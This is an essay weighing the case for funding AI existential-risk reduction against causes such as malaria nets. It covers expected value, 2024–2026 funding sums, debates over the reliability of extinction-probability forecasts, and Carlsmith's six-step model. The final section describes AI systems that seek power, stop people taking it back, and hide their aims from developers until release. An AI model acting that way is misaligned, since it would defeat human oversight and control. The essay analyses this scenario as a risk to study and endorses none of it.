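# Should reducing existential risk from AI be funded? The case against putting it before other causes, and the replies

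## The argument for funding, and the money at stake

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The textbook example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be horrific, but it would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Some researchers think advanced AI also poses an existential risk, because people might lose control of systems more capable than they are, or a few people might use such systems to kill or permanently subjugate the rest. An "AI catastrophe" here means an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Some AI companies share the worry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

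Philanthropists began funding work on the problem about ten years ago, with small sums. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), whose money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to students who wanted to start a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The programme's first cohort had five fellows, and later ones have had around 100, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field in 2026. Critics object that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, that nobody can show that grants make it less likely, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

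### How donors compare causes

Much of the dispute depends on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. Philosophers disagree about whether the chance is as good as the certainty.

A donor who thinks this way cares about the marginal dollar, the next dollar added to what others already spend. If a laboratory can already afford every qualified researcher who applies, one more dollar does little there, however good the laboratory is. The dollar also has an opportunity cost, which is the good it would have done in its best other use. Money granted to that laboratory might otherwise have bought malaria nets for a village. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, combines these ideas in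 the foundation's letter, writing that an extra dollar should do roughly the same good in any of its funds. If it doesn't, he argues, the staff should move money to the better fund until it does.

Few donors can calculate returns to that standard, so many use a rougher test of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the amount of harm at stake, so a disease that kills children matters more than one that gives them a rash. Tractability is how much of a problem a given addition of money or effort would remove. Malaria is fairly tractable because nets help prevent it, while nobody knows how to end civil wars by spending money. Neglectedness is how little people already spend on a problem. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said his foundation does not spend more on the health of American democracy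 partly because plenty of others already do.

### Five premises

The argument for putting AI risk ahead of other causes runs as follows.

1. An AI catastrophe has a non-negligible probability.
2. More money would lower that probability.
3. The loss would be immense.
4. Under uncertainty of this kind, one should choose by expected value, or by a rule that agrees with it.
5. The money would do less good elsewhere.

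Therefore donors should fund work against AI catastrophe before other causes.

Berger gave Smith a short version of the argument when he recalled how his foundation defended its early interest in AI: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome, and that justifies this attention." That sentence contains premises 1, 3 and 4 but leaves out 2 and 5. Someone could accept it and still give to malaria nets, either because they think grants don't change the probability or because they think nets do more good. Berger worked for years on global health and at first doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. In Coefficient Giving's letter, he reports that AI has since advanced faster than he expected, which bears on premise 1, and that more capable models have made safety experiments more tractable, which bears on premise 2.

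In symbols, let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe, Δp the amount by which a grant lowers it, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B the good that the same money would do elsewhere. The grant wins if

Δp × L > B.

Premise 1 limits how large Δp can be, since a grant cannot remove more risk than there is. Premise 2 is that Δp is above zero, and premise 3 is that L is huge. Premise 4 is that the two can be multiplied, and premise 5 is that B is smaller than their product.

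If a $10 million grant lowers the probability of human extinction from AI by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. That is $1,250 per life, compared with some thousands of dollars per life for the best health charities. If the grant lowers the probability by only one in a billion, it saves eight lives at $1.25 million each, and the health charities save far more lives for the same money. Both reductions are made-up figures, but the comparison depends on which is closer to the truth, and hardly anyone can tell a millionth from a billionth by intuition.

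### What critics conclude, and who is deciding

Critics attack every one of these premises, and they don't all want the same thing done with the money.

Some people think that reducing existential risk from AI should get no funding. Their position holds only if premise 1 or premise 2 is false, so that the money buys no worthwhile reduction in risk, or if there is a reason to reject premise 4. Pointing out that the probability is unknown is not enough, because an unknown probability may still be large.

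A more modest position is that work on AI risk deserves some money, but less than other causes. Its defenders can accept that the risk is real, that funding reduces it, and that extinction would be as bad as anything could be. They only have to reject premise 5, which is false if there is even one better use for the money.

Some critics would wait for better evidence before spending much. Their case depends on whether that evidence is coming and whether a dollar will still do as much good by then. Coefficient Giving argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more today than in two years. It adds that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. Critics who expect slower progress will give that possibility little weight, though Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work is worth doing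 on long timelines too. Organisations need time to build up on either forecast, but this favours funding them now only if they are worth building.

The right answer may also depend on who is giving the money. A private donor with a few thousand dollars can give all of it to one cause, because the gift is too small to change the marginal returns. A foundation that gives a billion dollars a year across several causes uses up the best opportunities with its own grants, so it has to decide what share each cause should get. A government spends other people's money, answers mainly to its own citizens, and already limits what it will pay to prevent an expected death on the roads or in hospitals. It can also reduce a risk by regulating, which may cost the treasury very little.

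Berger thinks some of these differences favour philanthropy. He told Smith that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack majority support among voters, and that foundations can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate. If he is right, a finance ministry could reasonably hold back from a project that a foundation could reasonably fund.

### The sums in 2026

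The table compares Coefficient Giving's AI spending with the budget of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to health and poverty programmes backed by strong evidence. GiveWell's figures come from its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a 26% stake in the maker of ChatGPT, is the newest of the large funders. Its figures come from Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

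| Funder and purpose | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell: all grants | – | $418 million | about $1 billion expected |
| Observer, on the OpenAI Foundation: all programmes | $7.6 million | – | at least $1 billion planned |

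Fieldbuilding means training people and starting organisations. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The staff also spend less time investigating each grant than they used to. They took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Deciding this quickly makes sense if time is short and the staff can recognise good projects, but it should worry anyone who doubts their ability to do so.

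Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, so about half now goes to AI, which is new. As late as March 2026, Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz have given more to global health than to any other cause over their career as donors. Their foundation still funds global health, and has raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion.

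GiveWell's growth also shows that an opportunity cost can change. Early in 2026 GiveWell lowered the bar that a programme must clear from eight times its benchmark of cost-effectiveness to six times. It expects the change to allow around $90 million in grants that it might not otherwise have made. Most of what it funds is well above the bar, but by its own measure the last dollar it gives now does about a quarter less good than before, which lowers B in the inequality. Coefficient Giving's AI spending has roughly tripled in a year, so Δp for the next dollar has probably fallen as well, though nobody has a measure for that. Coefficient Giving reports that it is limited more by staff time than by money, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Both are problems for an outside donor who can offer only money.

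Spending by governments and companies is harder to count. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research. The fund has more than £27 million (about $34 million), including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The whole fund is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in one month. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Any total for "safety spending" at such a company would therefore include some product development.

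Advocates of funding prefer to compare safety spending with spending on AI capabilities. Tuna, in Forbes India, points to the hundreds of billions of dollars that go into making AI more capable, and to the competitive pressure that comes with them. By that comparison, $1 billion for safety looks like neglect, although it looks roughly equal to GiveWell's budget. The neglectedness test doesn't specify which comparison to use, and comparing safety with capability spending doesn't show how much another dollar for safety would achieve.

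### The donations expected from AI wealth

Far larger sums may soon be available. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that giving away a tenth of the assets each year would mean around $40 billion of annual giving, four to five times what the Gates Foundation gives but still less than 10% of American philanthropy. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* cites a higher estimate from The Economist, that the two listings could make $430 billion available to charity, or about two Marshall Plans in today's money.

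Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so part of the forecast can now be given a dollar value. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) values Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $144 billion, based on the share price on 23 November. The largest part is the 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, that the company has given to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The rest is shares that employees have pledged and shares that Anthropic adds to match them. The seven co-founders have separately promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic describes those promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing with the regulator.

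It is uncertain how much of this money will reach working charities, and when. The estimate for the first group of commitments fell by $12 billion in four days as the share price slipped. Most employees cannot sell before the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Many of the employees' shares will go into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement. Anthropic owns its Public Benefit Fund outright, so the fund is not subject to the minimum annual payout required of private foundations. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University observes in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that transparency is also voluntary. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier donors did, but he says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that few technology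 executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The example that Anthropic develops for its own fund is help for workers displaced by AI, and the fund is not one for AI safety. Many Anthropic employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good and splits its money between global health, animal welfare and risks to humanity. The philosopher Peter Singer, who inspired much of the movement, told KSL that he sees a once-in-a-lifetime chance to act on extreme poverty. Some gains from AI are already going to this kind of work. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys malaria nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

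If people who made fortunes from AI are about to fund AI safety, an ordinary donor could leave the problem to them and buy bed nets instead. But Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, argued in December 2025 that a dollar is worth more to a cause now if much more money will reach it next year. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from a publication that Coefficient Giving mainly funds, adds that the new money may not reach every group. People who made their money at an AI company may hesitate to pay for campaigns to stop AI companies, so groups such as PauseAI could stay short of money even as total funding rises sharply.

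The new money may also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted relayed an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and other established funders of AI safety also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash would hit old and new donors together. One reply he collected is that this may not matter, because safety money would do much less good in a world where AI has stalled. But Chen also imagines a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's model. The reply would not apply in that case, because the donations would disappear while AI development continued.

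## Whether estimates of the probability can be trusted

The argument for funding starts from the premise that an AI catastrophe has a non-negligible probability, and people who defend that premise usually have a number in mind. Some people put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century at one in three, while others put it below one in a million. Which estimate a donor believes can determine whether they make AI risk their priority or give to another cause, such as malaria nets.

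Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to disregard all such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by generalising from past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust their judgement. They think all three methods fail for extinction from AI.

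They object specifically to governments using these estimates to justify burdensome policies, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly. They have no objection to forecasting as research, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation could therefore accept their conclusion and keep using forecasts, although it would still have to consider their reasons.

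### No past cases and no theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it. They concede that other forecasts have this problem to some degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. Forecasters could group a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from treaties, but extinction from AI is much less like anything on record.

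Scott Alexander, who takes the risk seriously, agrees that base rates don't help much. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he notes that there have been about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming without any of them wiping out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he says that a more intelligent species has also arisen from an earlier human ancestor and wiped it out about a dozen times, which suggests one near 100%. Choosing between these reference classes takes as much argument as the original question.

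Estimates of extinction risk can be unreliable even when they are based on good data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a dataset of over 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data span three orders of magnitude, and the estimate extends the pattern across another seven. If the pattern curves down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times too high.

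A theory can sometimes support a probability estimate when past cases can't. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts, even though nobody has seen an impact destroy a civilisation. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but that assumption is shaky, and the estimate doesn't bear on whether people would lose control of the AI. Others split the risk into steps and multiply the probabilities, though they still have to use judgement to estimate the probability of each step.

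So what remains is judgement, or in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, "feelings dressed up as numbers".

### What ignorance permits

Alexander calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to conclude that AI is probably fine because nobody knows what will happen, and he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead with it.

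Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody has a base rate for that, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless. It also wouldn't help to list a hundred things the aliens might want and put the risk at 1% because killing everyone is only one of them. The items on such a list aren't equally likely, and a more inventive person could lower the estimate just by making the list longer.

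He is right about this, but ignorance doesn't justify a high number either. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. His attempt at humility produces a number 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

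In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander defends his own rule of assigning 50% under total ignorance. This rule has the same flaw as the list of alien motives, because it treats extinction as one of two equally likely possibilities, while the list treated it as one of a hundred. But he doesn't apply the rule to AI. He says that people know quite a lot that is relevant, including that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that a probability is a clear way to report what they conclude after weighing it all.

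Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities. They object that people who weigh the evidence on existential risk from AI reach widely different estimates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix that in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics, worked on questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the organisers offered prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

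No one can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so for the long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that if everyone else is working hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to work hard too. In earlier trials, such as forecasts about the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method did as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for AI risk, where extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. They add that forecasters in any later tournament could copy the published medians.

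The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. These figures leave out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so each group's estimate would presumably be higher if it included them.

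The discussion hardly changed anyone's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed and events would never prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

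Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, met nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Alexander quotes him at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The tournament also ended just before the release of ChatGPT. But Alexander doesn't think any of this is enough to dismiss the result, partly because the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023 and found that most had not changed their minds. Alexander lowered his own estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%, still far above either group's median.

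The wording of a question can affect the estimate more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, it first mentioned the odds of some unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes the fall to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain people to stay near a number they have just seen. Asking for a percentage may also anchor people, since they rarely use percentages below 1%.

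| Who answered | Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 240 million |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | 2% | 160 million |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 30 million |
| College graduates, asked for "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | about 270 |

The experts and superforecasters disagree by a factor of eight, but on either figure the expected loss is enormous. By contrast, if the estimate in the last row were right, extinction from AI would be a smaller problem than road accidents in one large city. There is little reason to think college graduates know the answer, but the experiment shows how little basis an untrained person's estimate has. Experts may be steadier, though the background material the organisers gave them listed several earlier estimates of around 5%, which may have influenced them.

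Participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters thought AI less likely than nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, so they were evidently not ranking causes by probability alone. However, they could choose only among existential risks, not other causes such as malaria nets.

### Whether a track record can settle it

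Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records are no help in choosing between forecasters who disagree about existential risk from AI, because the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize the error that matters most, which is saying 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

Forecasters commonly use two scores to measure accuracy. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and closer to zero is better. The same 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. With either score, forecasters who have a definite belief do best on average by reporting it honestly.

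Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is better, and the question is how many forecasts it would take for their scores to show it.

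G's floor is ε = 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below the floor, and F has no advantage on the rest. On the events below the floor, F's average advantage is about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score. Averaging over all the events multiplies these by ε, which gives about ε²/4 = 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and ε³/3 = 0.0000003 for the Brier score.

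Luck easily hides gaps this small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at roughly 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). The gap is detectable only if it is larger than this standard deviation, so N must be larger than 0.1 divided by the gap squared. Because the gap is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ respectively. With ε at 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

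Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they conclude that the overestimation of rare risks is "empirically undetectable". The huge numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical on 99% of them, so most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. An even simpler check is to take someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and see whether any happen. If the forecasts are right, the chance that none happens is only about 5%, so seeing none would be good evidence that the forecasts were too high.

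But a forecaster's record would have to cover the right kind of event. A forecaster who has been accurate about 300 possible floods and bank failures hasn't shown any skill at predicting what superintelligent AI would do. The shortage of comparable cases is the more serious obstacle, and no scoring rule can make up for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes forecasts up. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure has a reason to give a higher number. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or almost nothing. The best report under the logarithmic score is the average, 1%. Whether this is a distortion depends on how people use the number. A donor who chooses by expected value needs that average, because a 50% chance of a 2% risk is a 1% risk.

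The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's short-run forecasts with events. When it was published, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

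This favors the experts, but only slightly, because the four questions concern the same trend and are closer to a single test. Events can also refute a forecast of slow progress long before they can refute a forecast of fast progress. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so the people who have been right so far are about as worried as the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted roughly this result.

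They do support forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on the economy, because these can build a relevant track record. The Forecasting Research Institute now collects such forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it described in *Introducing LEAP*. Even for nearer events, the questions are hard to get right. The institute had to revise its first report after critics pointed out an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict other people's views.

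The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panellists' 2026 forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do more or less any work that people do, would arrive. But people who agreed on the date could still disagree about the danger. When the institute asked tournament participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was still 1%, compared with 6% for the experts.

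A later round of the panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered the danger itself. The panellists forecast the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. They also forecast losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. It should be possible to check those last two forecasts within a few years, and their subjects are at least closer to AI catastrophe than elections are.

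### Who gets asked, and which way they err

Narayanan and Kapoor think the published estimates are probably too high, because of who gives them. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and then spend their careers among colleagues who believe it too. In the AI safety community, they say, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. The professional forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism community, where concern about existential risk is common. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

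Another problem with surveys is that the people who reply may not be representative. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly asks published AI researchers about the risk, and its critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Only about 17% of those invited answered the 2022 survey. Such a low response rate makes the median unreliable, but the results are still informative. Alexander reads the group's results as showing that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. If half of the 17% who replied put the risk at 5% or more, then at least one in twelve of all the researchers invited holds that view, even if everyone who didn't reply thinks the risk is zero.

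Selection also doesn't show that the selected people are wrong. Volcanologists probably worry about volcanoes more than most people do, partly because of who becomes a volcanologist and partly because of what volcanologists know. We have to look at the arguments to tell the effect of selection from the effect of knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons tournament participants gave and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, about AI persuading people to hand over critical systems or AI leaving Earth to look for resources in space.

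Some biases push estimates down instead. titotal, who is sceptical of all these numbers, mentions that people tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and that they avoid information that might make them feel doomed. The tournament's record on AI progress fits the first of these. It would be hard to be confident whether all the biases together raise or lower the estimates.

### From restricting people to spending money

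Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only the reasons why the estimates might be too high. In a footnote they accept that there are also reasons why the estimates might be too low, but they find these less persuasive and put the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions. This burden comes from liberal political philosophy, which holds that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that forbids a company to release a model openly owes the company and its users a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch, because they lose something definite.

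This is persuasive as an argument about coercion, but it can't help anyone estimate the probability. A court that acquits for lack of evidence hasn't shown that the defendant is innocent. Anyone estimating the risk has to look for errors that make it seem too low as well as too high, whoever carries the burden of proof in a debate about regulation.

Spending also needs much less justification than restricting people does. A foundation that pays for AI safety research restricts nobody. A government that does so uses compulsory taxes, but governments routinely fund things that many reasonable taxpayers would rather not pay for, such as particle accelerators and opera houses. Narayanan and Kapoor do warn that if officials believed in even a 1% risk of billions of deaths, they might increase spending by orders of magnitude. A government would need a better explanation for a programme of that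 size than for a research fund of £27 million.

A donor who funds a campaign to stop AI development is paying to restrict people, and the campaigners will have to justify that to the public. A grant to study how AI systems work internally doesn't need that justification. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and this kind of research may well qualify. A donor choosing between causes must apply a harder test, because a grant can do some good and still do less than the same money spent on malaria nets.

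One reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty also applies to their own position. They say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is a confident claim about a future they call unpredictable. Defenders of forecasting similarly argue that calling the risk "negligible" or "not urgent" is also an estimate, but one too vague to check. They add that numbers show how opinion shifts as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still telling readers not to expect one.

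But an invasion has many precedents, and that question had an answer within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people communicate as well with numbers as defenders of the practice think. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist if their estimate were about a thousandth of that.

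Still, a donor can't avoid acting on some estimate. Suppose a foundation turns down a $10 million AI safety grant and gives the money to a health charity that saves a life for every $5,000, or 2,000 lives in total. The grant would have saved as many in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in four million. If the foundation wants to save as many lives as it can in expectation and still prefers the charity, it is acting as if the grant would lower the probability by less than that. It can avoid this implication only by using a different rule for such decisions.

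The foundation can't tell from the forecasts alone whether it is right, because that also depends on how much of the risk the grant would remove. If the grant would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, it beats the charity as long as the risk is above 0.25%, and about three quarters of the tournament's AI experts and more than half of its superforecasters put the risk above that. If the grant would remove only a millionth, the risk would have to be above 25%, and at least three quarters of the experts put it at 12% or lower.

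The forecasts also take into account the safety work that people expect to happen anyway. Another reader of the essay illustrated this with asteroids. If astronomers were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. A low forecast for AI may likewise mean that the forecaster expects other people to pay for making it safe.

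## How a high or a low probability is reached

One person may put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%. They can see more easily why they disagree if each splits the path to catastrophe into steps, estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the estimates. Each estimate is still a judgement, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain, but other people can see which judgements produce the total.

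### Carlsmith's six steps

Most attempts to estimate the probability follow a model by Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from humanity without anyone having intended it. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power or influence. A system with the wrong goal might therefore try to gain power and to stop people from taking it back, a difficulty that people don't face when cleaning up a leak at a nuclear plant.

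| Step, if the ones above it have happened | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than systems that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
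| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **2%** | **12%** |

The last two columns change each of the first five estimates by ten percentage points, well within the range of reasonable disagreement, and the higher total is more than six times the lower one. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%, though his note announcing the change gives only the new total.

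Carlsmith puts the third step at only 40%, even though he agrees that it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power under any circumstances. Developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many of the systems that wouldn't. But a system might hide its aims until its developers released it, or a company might release a system it knew to be risky because a rival was about to do the same.

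He is also unsure about the fifth step, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might well contain the systems responsible before the damage became permanent.

### How multiplication goes wrong

A sequence of events can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. If six steps each have an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is about 26%. People tend to overlook this, so someone who finds each part of the argument plausible may wrongly conclude that catastrophe is 80% likely.

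People who do multiply the probabilities can make the opposite mistake, by treating steps as independent when they have a common cause. Suppose two steps each have a 10% chance of happening if governments are competent and a 90% chance if they aren't, and that competent and incompetent governments are equally likely. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, so multiplying the two gives 25%. The true chance that both happen is 41%, because if the first happens, governments are probably incompetent, which raises the chance of the second to 82%.

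Carlsmith tries to avoid this by estimating each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, but he warns that it is hard to imagine that situation fully. To estimate his fifth step, you have to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage even though everyone had reasons to prevent it, and where people are probably worse at controlling AI than we are.

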